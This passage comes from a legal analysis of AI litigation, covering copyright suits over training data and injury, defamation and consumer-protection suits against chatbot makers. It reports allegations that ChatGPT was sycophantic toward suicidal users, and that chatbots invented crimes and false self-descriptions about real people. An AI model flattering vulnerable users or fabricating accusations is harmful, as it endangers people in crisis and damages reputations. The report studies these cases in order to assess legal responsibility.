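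The ruling's meaning for chatbots is less clear. Ross's product only retrieved existing text, and the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. But Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the rights holders' group Copyright Alliance, sees the ruling as a threat to generative AI companies. He has a point about one defense. Ross lost even though its customers never saw the headnotes, so an AI company cannot expect to win merely because its training copies stay inside the company. But Ross did the same job as Westlaw for the same customers, while a chatbot does thousands of jobs that no single book does.

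### Bartz: one set of books, two answers

In 2024, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, including at least two million in July 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025).

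Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, according to his own summary, reproduced in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025). He also allowed the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books, so the case did not include the most obvious kind of harm. Alsup compared the possibility that Claude would help people write competing books to teaching schoolchildren to write well, and said copyright is not meant to prevent such competition.

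Alsup treated the pirated copies as a separate use that training could not excuse, because Anthropic had kept them in a permanent "central library" and retained some after deciding never to train on them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him going further and calling piracy of books that were available to buy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trained on the copies at once and then deleted them. He added that he did not need that rule to decide the case. Alsup (2025) also quoted a concession that Anthropic's lawyer made at the hearing: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

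Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* says Alsup "glossed over" market harm. The criticism is partly fair, because his comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write leaves out how fast a model writes. But he had to rule on the evidence before him, which included no infringing output.

### Kadrey: the wrong arguments

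Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled on a suit by 13 authors against Meta, which had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. He also found the training highly transformative and ruled for the company. But he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but tests never drew more than 50 words from any of their books. They also claimed to have lost the licence fees that Meta would otherwise have paid. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because they were owed fees only if Meta needed permission, which was the question he had to decide. He thought market dilution could have won the case, but the authors barely mentioned it and offered no evidence of it, while Meta produced evidence that Llama had not hurt their sales. His ruling established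 only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Contreras (2026), a law professor, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" in his lecture slides.

The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, so a good enough purpose could excuse the downloads. Anthropic (2025) soon told Alsup that *Kadrey* had changed the law and asked him to reconsider or allow an early appeal, although one trial judge's opinion does not bind another.

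### Would a flood of AI books count as harm?

The three trial judges took different views of almost every kind of market harm.

| Kind of harm | Bibas (*Ross*) | Alsup (*Bartz*) | Chhabria (*Kadrey*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product replaces the original | Yes, and it mattered most | No claim that Claude's output copied the books | No, at most 50 words |
| Lost fees for training licences | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
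| A flood of new competing works | Did not arise | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had no evidence |

Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year. Then people start using a chatbot to publish thousands of romances at 99 cents each, and her sales fall to 6,000, although none of the new books copies a sentence of hers. Alsup would ignore the 4,000 lost sales, while Chhabria would count them if the novelist could prove that training on copyrighted books had caused them.

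One argument for ignoring the sales a novelist loses to AI-written romances is that copyright protects her words, not the genre. A thousand human rivals could learn from her books and take the same sales without owing her anything. A second argument is that her books contribute almost nothing to the chatbot's ability, since a model trained without them would write romances about as well.

The Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if copying like the defendant's became widespread, so the contribution of one author's books is probably the wrong measure of market harm. If no company could train on copyrighted novels, chatbots might write much worse romances. Section 107 also refers to the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use here is the copying that gave the chatbot its skill. Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a chatbot and teaching schoolchildren to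 write, because no child can produce countless competing books in the time a chatbot takes. He expected little harm to famous authors and more to writers of ordinary genre fiction.

The statute's wording slightly favours Chhabria, but it is not decisive, because judges already ignore some harm from copying, such as sales lost because of a critic's quotations. The evidence may be the bigger obstacle. The novelist would have to separate the effect of training on copyrighted books from the effect of everything else in a chatbot's training. The cleanest comparison would be with an equally large model trained only on old or licensed books, which she cannot build.

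### The law at the end of 2026

No federal appeals court has decided whether training a generative model is fair use. *Ross* binds the trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, at least where a company trains a tool on a competitor's material to do the competitor's job. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* bind no other judge. *Kadrey* has gone no further on fair use. According to Contreras's slides of July 2026, a trial is still to come on other issues, mainly whether Meta illegally shared parts of the books with other people while downloading them.

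In *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees an emerging consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other questions. Many more judges will rule on these issues. The UBC Wiki, a guide for librarians, gives a count of 80 US copyright suits against AI companies by 7 February 2026. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Cleary Gottlieb expected requests for decisive rulings during the year in cases against Google, Stability AI and NVIDIA.

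The most important pending case is *The New York Times*'s 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. A judge in New York now handles it together with suits by the *Daily News*, The Intercept, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting. Both sides have asked for summary judgment. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers claimed rights in 10.8 million works and that several outside briefs opposed the market dilution theory.

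OpenAI argues that training on the articles was transformative and that ChatGPT rarely repeats them. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate is low, but it implies about 1,200 verbatim outputs per billion chats. The count also comes from one side's expert and leaves out close paraphrases and summaries, which may draw more readers away from a newspaper.

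The publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot answers a user's question by looking up an article and writing from it. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they also deny giving any implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from their conduct. Their claim over retrieval looks stronger than their claim over training, because a reader who gets the substance of a story from ChatGPT may not open the newspaper. That is much closer to what Ross did to Westlaw than training is.

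The publishers may not need to rely on market dilution. New York is in the Second Circuit, which held in 1994 that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles was unfair partly because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission. News organisations now sell AI companies permission to use their articles. The publishers can argue that because this market exists, counting their lost fees as harm is not circular. OpenAI also has a good precedent from the Second Circuit, which held in 2015 that Google, which did not show readers whole books, could scan millions of them to make them searchable.

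In September 2026 the Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability, Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported. Judges may accept or reject the government's view of fair use. Ross promptly cited the statement in its own appeal, and Thomson Reuters answered that it did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross later that month.

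### What Anthropic's pirated books could have cost

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can seek statutory damages without proving a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and a jury can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to bring a class action. After duplicates and books without a timely registration were removed, the class action covered a little over 482,000 books.

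| Damages per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the minimum | $361.5 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful copying | $72.3 billion |

The settlement therefore cost Anthropic about four times the statutory minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. If a jury had awarded a tenth of the maximum, $15,000 a book, the total would have been $7.2 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, in one of the largest private fundraisings in history.

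The evidence of wilfulness was damaging to Anthropic. When a co-founder saw that a new pirate library was ready to download, he wrote to colleagues "[J]ust in time!", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to another pirate site. Jurors would have read these messages at a trial due in December 2025. On 11 August Alsup refused to pause the case while Anthropic sought an appeal. If the company had appealed after a verdict, it would ordinarily have had to provide security for the whole award or risk having to pay it during the appeal. It agreed to settle later in August.

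Anthropic's victory on training did not reduce these risks, because the claims over the library did not depend on training. But settling probably protected that victory, which the authors had strong reason to appeal. The settlement also left Alsup's opinion in place for other AI companies to cite. The authors avoided a risk by settling too, since Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to overturn the decision that let them sue as a class.

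Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, at about $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. Authors share what remains with their publishers. The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the payout was too small and, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), that the lawyers were getting too much.

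By the same arithmetic, the minimum statutory damages against OpenAI would be $8.1 billion if all 10.8 million works in the New York case qualified. The actual figure is likely to be much lower because the law treats a compilation as one work, and OpenAI can argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation.

### What the suits have changed in practice

The clearest effect is on where companies get their data. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys a book and scans it may train on it. At $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for under $10 million, less than a hundredth of what it paid for pirating them, so companies have a strong reason to buy. Authors gain very little from the new rule, because they receive a single royalty on a new copy and nothing on a second-hand one.

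Licensing has also spread. OpenAI and Google have made multimillion-dollar deals with Reddit, *The Wall Street Journal* and others, according to EFF, a digital rights group that considers training almost certainly fair use. EFF puts the market for training data at $2.5 billion. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal under which an AI company would pay $5,000 a book for three years, with half going to the author. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the AI music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno. Both settlements included a licence.

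Companies may also make these payments to get a live feed, an archive behind a paywall or a well-organised file. The threat of a lawsuit still raises the price, but the more licences companies sign, the easier it becomes for a plaintiff in New York to show that a market for training data exists.

Lawsuits have also revealed facts that the companies did not publish, such as which pirate libraries they used and how often ChatGPT repeats news articles. Much else remains under seal, including the full October briefs in the *Times* case. No suit has created a general duty to disclose training data. Legislators created the duties that exist, such as those in California and the European Union.

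The Anthropic settlement resolved few legal questions. It covers only past liability for pirated works, as Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* explains, so it gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and owners of unregistered books get nothing from the settlement fund. The Ninth Circuit, which could have chosen between Alsup's and Chhabria's views, never heard the case.

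In December 2025 John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several other writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity individually rather than as a class. They complained that class settlements let AI companies settle valuable claims for too little money.

### Does a model contain the works?

Judges in Europe decide whether a company's copying fits one of the specific exceptions that legislators have written, rather than applying a four-factor test. The first big European rulings therefore depended on whether a trained model itself contains copies, a question American judges have mostly skipped.

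The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025 in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT print the lyrics almost word for word. The judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" (translation quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026) and that this was copying. An exception in EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner objects, but the judges held that it covers analysing works, not memorising them. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output, although users had typed the prompts. The decision was open to appeal, and it does not make all training illegal in Germany. An appeals court in Hamburg has held that a nonprofit that assembled a dataset for training image models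 stayed within the exception.

A week earlier, in London, Getty Images had lost most of its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an illegal copy of its photographs, and that Stability had brought the model into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the model was not a copy, because it had learned from the photographs but did not store them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions that sometimes reproduced its watermark. The judge let it appeal on whether the model was a copy.

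The evidence explains part of the difference. GEMA could show the judges nearly complete lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claim over copied pictures. A short song that appears on thousands of websites is also much easier for a model to memorise than one photograph among billions. If the London reading holds, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain without infringing copyright there, as long as the model does not store the works. Under the Munich reading, a company that offers the same model in Germany would be liable for any work that a simple prompt can make it reproduce.

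## What rules are injury suits setting for AI products?

People who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death rely mostly on state common law, most of which predates computers, while copyright plaintiffs have a statute with four factors to argue about. Injury suits multiplied in 2025 and 2026, but none appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026. So far they have produced some rulings on early motions, one complete win for a company and a group of settlements.

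### Negligence, defects and causes

The headband company shows how the main claims differ. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so the burned man has to prove that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused his burn. Evidence that managers ignored internal burn statistics would help him a great deal.

Under strict product liability, the company pays if the headband is defective, even if its engineers were careful. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A product with a sound design can still be defective if it lacks a needed warning.

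Under either claim, the man must also prove causation, meaning that the burn would not have happened without the headband and was foreseeable enough that it is fair to make the company pay. Neither part is hard to prove when the burn is under an electrode.

Both are hard to prove in a suicide case. Judges traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of responsibility, with exceptions such as a hospital's duty to protect a patient. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these people would have come to harm whatever ChatGPT wrote, so the figure cannot show that it caused a particular death. But the saved conversations give a jury a much fuller record than it would have in a case about a song or a film.

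The causation question also depends on who is suing. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A suit in state court concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and his estate's suit in federal court concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about Soelberg's use of ChatGPT.

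### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the cases that followed

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent suit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and the company's two founders. She also sued Google, which she accused of helping to develop the app. She alleged that the app drew her son into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship and lacked basic protections for children.

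On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial due that November. Other families were settling with the same defendants. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expected lengthy litigation because the main legal questions remained open.

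The leading case is now *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. In their amended complaint, they claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and missing warnings. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT (Kang 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. No jury has heard the case yet.

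The misuse defence looks weaker than the causation defence. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though a jury may reduce the damages for foreseeable misuse. A company would find it hard to argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen an unhappy teenager confiding in a chatbot.

Lawyers filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In February 2026 a California judge brought twelve cases together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). One judge can now rule on the questions they share, but each family keeps its own case, unlike in a class action.

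The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the twelve. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors. Age checks and parental controls, the remedies legislators discuss most, would not have protected the adults.

### Is a chatbot a product?

If a chatbot is a service and not a product, strict liability does not apply and the plaintiff has to prove negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that judges have usually treated software as a service. Judges have also refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which judges had treated as products, and suggested that software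 that fails to work as intended might be a product too.

Conway took a middle course, treating Character.AI as a product if the defect lies in the app's design and not in the ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*. A missing age check clearly concerns design.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a suit by a father who blames the Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide, Google argues that outputs which change from one conversation to the next are unsuitable for product liability, as Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports. Every headband of one model, by contrast, delivers the same current. Google's argument falls short because the company still chooses the training, the standing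 instructions and the safeguards. It can also measure how often a model responds badly to a person in crisis, much as a manufacturer can count burns per thousand users.

Conway's distinction is harder to apply to the central complaint in the ChatGPT cases, that the model agreed with users when it should have challenged them. The tendency to agree comes from training, which is part of the product's design, but users encounter it only in the model's words. On social media, a judge can separate endless scrolling from the posts, but a chatbot's design produces the text itself. The judge in San Francisco may have to decide whether training a model to flatter people is a design defect when the only evidence of it is what the model wrote.

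European legislators have settled part of this by statute. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm.

### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures, so a judge usually cannot award damages for speech that is offensive or a bad influence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Parents who blamed songs, films or video games for a death generally lost.

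Character Technologies wanted the same protection. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat chatbot output as speech "at this stage". According to an Associated Press story reproduced by the Free Speech Center, she also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. She did not rule that the output is unprotected, though people often read her decision that way.

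AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the judge got it wrong. The critics' best point is that a reader's right to receive information need not depend on who or what wrote it. For example, if Florida banned chatbots from discussing abortion, it would be strange for a court to see no free speech problem.

But even if chatbot output is speech, free speech law would not block every claim against the companies. The law already allows damages for fraud and defamation, and a duty to check ages or warn parents does not depend on what the chatbot says. Free speech law is more of an obstacle to a claim that ChatGPT should have written something different to a distressed adult.

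No appeals court considered these questions in *Garcia*. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the settlement then ended the case. Lawyers cite her opinion most, but it binds no other judge.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Under Section 230 of a 1996 statute, a website is not the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". If someone lies about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. A chatbot's sentences do not obviously come from another user. Chris Cox, who wrote the provision with Ron Wyden, agrees that it does not protect AI output, as Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

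The companies' supporters mainly reply that a model draws on text other people wrote and that it responds to a user's prompt. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies on cases in which judges treated algorithms as neutral channels for other people's content. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers that third parties had created the content in all of those cases. The Daily Journal's reading of the statute seems better. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is closer to those cases than one that invents a criminal conviction.

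On 24 March 2026, Judge Seeborg reached opposite conclusions about Section 230 in two cases over fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and he held that Section 230 did not protect the company. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 did protect it.

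Seeborg still dismissed the Bouck suit in June. He agreed with Meta that if it had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was really about false statements in the sale of securities, and a 1998 federal statute bars such suits under state law. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this a familiar "switcheroo", in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 defeats the rest of the case. In July another judge followed Seeborg and dismissed two similar suits.

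Companies have used Section 230 less in chatbot cases than one might expect. Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*, and Google left it out of its motion in a Delaware defamation case. The companies may doubt that it applies, or want to avoid a ruling that it doesn't. Congress has not clarified whether it does. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

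### Defamation: Walters and Starbuck

Only one of these disputes has ended with a ruling based on evidence. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely claimed that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company on 19 May 2025 because the journalist had quickly realised that the text was false, ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong, and Walters had lost nothing. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", but he could not show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

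The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including invented convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google did not contend that any of them was true. It argued that he had not adequately alleged that anyone else received them, that Google acted with actual malice or that he suffered a loss. On 24 July 2026 the judge rejected all three arguments and let the case proceed.

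Her ruling is narrower than it may look. In Delaware, a claim survives this stage if success is "reasonably conceivable", a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require. Google also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself, including its claim that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him and its "admission" of engineered political bias. The judge would not rule out, before discovery, that the tool could "review and understand its own programming" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). Google is surely right that this is poor evidence, because the same tool had invented an ex-wife for him. Google's records should provide better evidence in discovery.

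The most useful difference between the two cases is whether the plaintiff had told the company about the false statements. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction. Starbuck complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, exchanged emails with a Google employee and wrote twice to the company in the summer of 2025, and is suing over statements that came afterwards. A company that ignores specific complaints is easier to accuse of recklessness, so developers have a reason to set up a way to receive and act on them. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar falsehoods, and that case settled.

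### State attorneys general and a bankrupt defendant

State officials mostly sue under consumer protection laws, which prohibit misleading customers. This lets them avoid some of the hardest questions in the families' cases. A state does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and Section 230 does little to protect a company from claims about its own advertising.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, alleging that they had marketed the app as safe while it exposed children to sexual content and self-harm material. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Character.AI had about 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. If Kentucky's share matched its share of the US population, about 28,000 accounts, and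 the court counted one violation per account, the penalty would be around $57 million. The court could count violations quite differently and has not ruled on the allegations.

Florida then filed what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first suit by a state against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation. Eight state attorneys general brought their own suits against OpenAI in October.

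Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits. A state can usually keep enforcing its laws, but it has to join the other creditors to collect money. The company planned to auction the platform on 1 December, along with the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, and the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The only bidder the company disclosed had existed for one day when the company picked it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

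More than 40 attorneys general objected. The states had gone to court to protect children from the app, and by November they were asking a bankruptcy judge to protect the children's chats from the next owner. The judge must also consider how much creditors will recover.

### What changed after the suits

Companies and legislators acted soon after several of the suits, but the suits were not the only pressure on them.

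| Date | Lawsuits and official action | Company changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces new safety measures, including prompts that direct users to a crisis line |
| 25–26 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about children; the next day the Raines sue | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages and launches parental controls |
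| 13 October 2025 | California enacts its companion chatbot law | |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | The next day Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

OpenAI announced its parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them five weeks later. It had probably started work on them before the suit, so the suit is more likely to have affected the timing than the idea. Character.AI made its largest change a year after Garcia sued, five months after Conway's ruling and one day after the Senate bill. That timing fits political pressure at least as well as fear of damages. Meta tightened its rules for teenagers in the autumn of 2025 after a Reuters investigation into its chatbot guidelines, not after a suit of this kind.

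The evidence that lawsuits influenced officials is stronger. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) states that several states began investigating the company after the 2024 suit. Garcia (2025) submitted documents from her case to the Senate with her testimony. In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced the companion chatbot bill three months after she sued, and she campaigned for it with him. The suits therefore mattered partly because they gave legislators a documented story and a witness long before any court decided who was at fault.

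The California law, in force since January 2026, is more specific than any of the rulings. A company must tell users they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An injured person can sue for $1,000 per violation or for actual damages, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law, which the state's attorney general enforces.

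Courts still have to interpret the statute. In November 2026 lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google under it, alleging that a Gemini feature in the search engine on her school laptop had helped her plan her suicide (EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026)). A judge may have to decide whether an AI search tool is a "companion".

The companies can reverse changes they made voluntarily. The states warned in the bankruptcy that a buyer could drop Character.AI's limits on minors.

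### Can a developer tell what to do?

Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that court rulings could set de facto standards. The main objection is that rulings can't provide a clear standard, because people use chatbots for almost anything. OpenAI alone faces suits over delusions, stalking, an epilepsy patient's medication and a mass shooting, and the safest response in one case may be harmful in another. If ChatGPT ended every conversation about suicide, OpenAI might avoid some liability but abandon people who had nobody else to talk to. A jury would hear from a bereaved family but not from people helped by similar conversations.

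In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Since a California ruling in 1976, therapists in many states have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. If judges gave chatbot companies a similar duty, the companies would have to monitor private conversations and decide which to report to the police.

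Courts can issue precise orders when the problem is narrow. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco judge that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order came within about a week of her suit and applied only to that account.

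Defenders of the common law reply that judges have always had to fit old rules to new products. Until 1916, a person injured by a defective car could usually sue only the dealer who sold it to them. New York's highest court then held that the manufacturer owed a duty of care too, and other states followed. California judges later decided that electricity becomes a product once it reaches the customer. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), judges are doing the same when they extend their reasoning about social media design to chatbots. The "reasonable care" standard is deliberately vague, and it lets a jury compare a company with its competitors. As more developers adopt crisis procedures and age checks, a company without them will find it harder to call its conduct reasonable.

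The reply is convincing over the long run, but the rule about car manufacturers took more than 60 years to develop from earlier cases on poisons and other dangerous goods. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month the California cases came before one judge. The first jury to consider whether GPT-4o's design was defective will be judging a model the public can no longer use in ChatGPT.

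## What happened when earlier technologies were governed through lawsuits?

Courts took longer to judge asbestos than they will to judge GPT-4o, even if a jury hears the GPT-4o case after OpenAI has retired the model. Clarence Borel began installing insulation in Texas in 1936. He sued the manufacturers in 1969 and died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, before the case came to trial.

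### Asbestos: one worker, then 730,000 claims

Borel could not easily sue his employers, because workers' compensation law gives injured employees fixed benefits and in return bars most suits against the employer. So he sued the companies that made the insulation. Wisdom (1973), writing for the Fifth Circuit, treated the case as one about a manufacturer's duty to warn. The court held the companies strictly liable. They had not tested their products and had ignored research on the dangers that had been public for more than 30 years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973). The jury had set damages at just under $80,000. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1974.

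Any insulation worker with scarred lungs could now bring a similar claim, and so could people in many other trades. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a study for the RAND Institute for Civil Justice, reports about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002. Companies and their insurers had spent more than $70 billion. Of each dollar, 42 cents reached claimants, 31 cents went on defence costs, and 27 cents went on the claimants' own lawyers and related costs. The claimants' share averages about $40,000 each, although many of them had not yet been paid.

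If the sickest should come first, the money also went to the wrong people. People without cancer brought 90 per cent of new claims, and RAND found some evidence that most of them could still do everything they had done before. They had reason to sue early because filing deadlines were approaching and defendants were going bankrupt. But mesothelioma can take decades to appear, so a worker who fell ill in 2005 might find that the company responsible had already paid out all its money. At least 73 defendants had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos producer, did so in 1982, and from 2001 the trust that took over its debts paid 5 per cent of a claim's agreed value.

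As the original asbestos manufacturers failed, lawyers sued companies with weaker ties to the material, including textile and food businesses whose buildings happened to contain it. By 2002 there were at least 8,400 defendants. Carroll and colleagues point out that this weakens deterrence, because an executive who thinks liability has little to do with her company's conduct has no reason to change it. Claims also received less individual consideration, as most settled for flat fees and some trials grouped as many as 100 cases.

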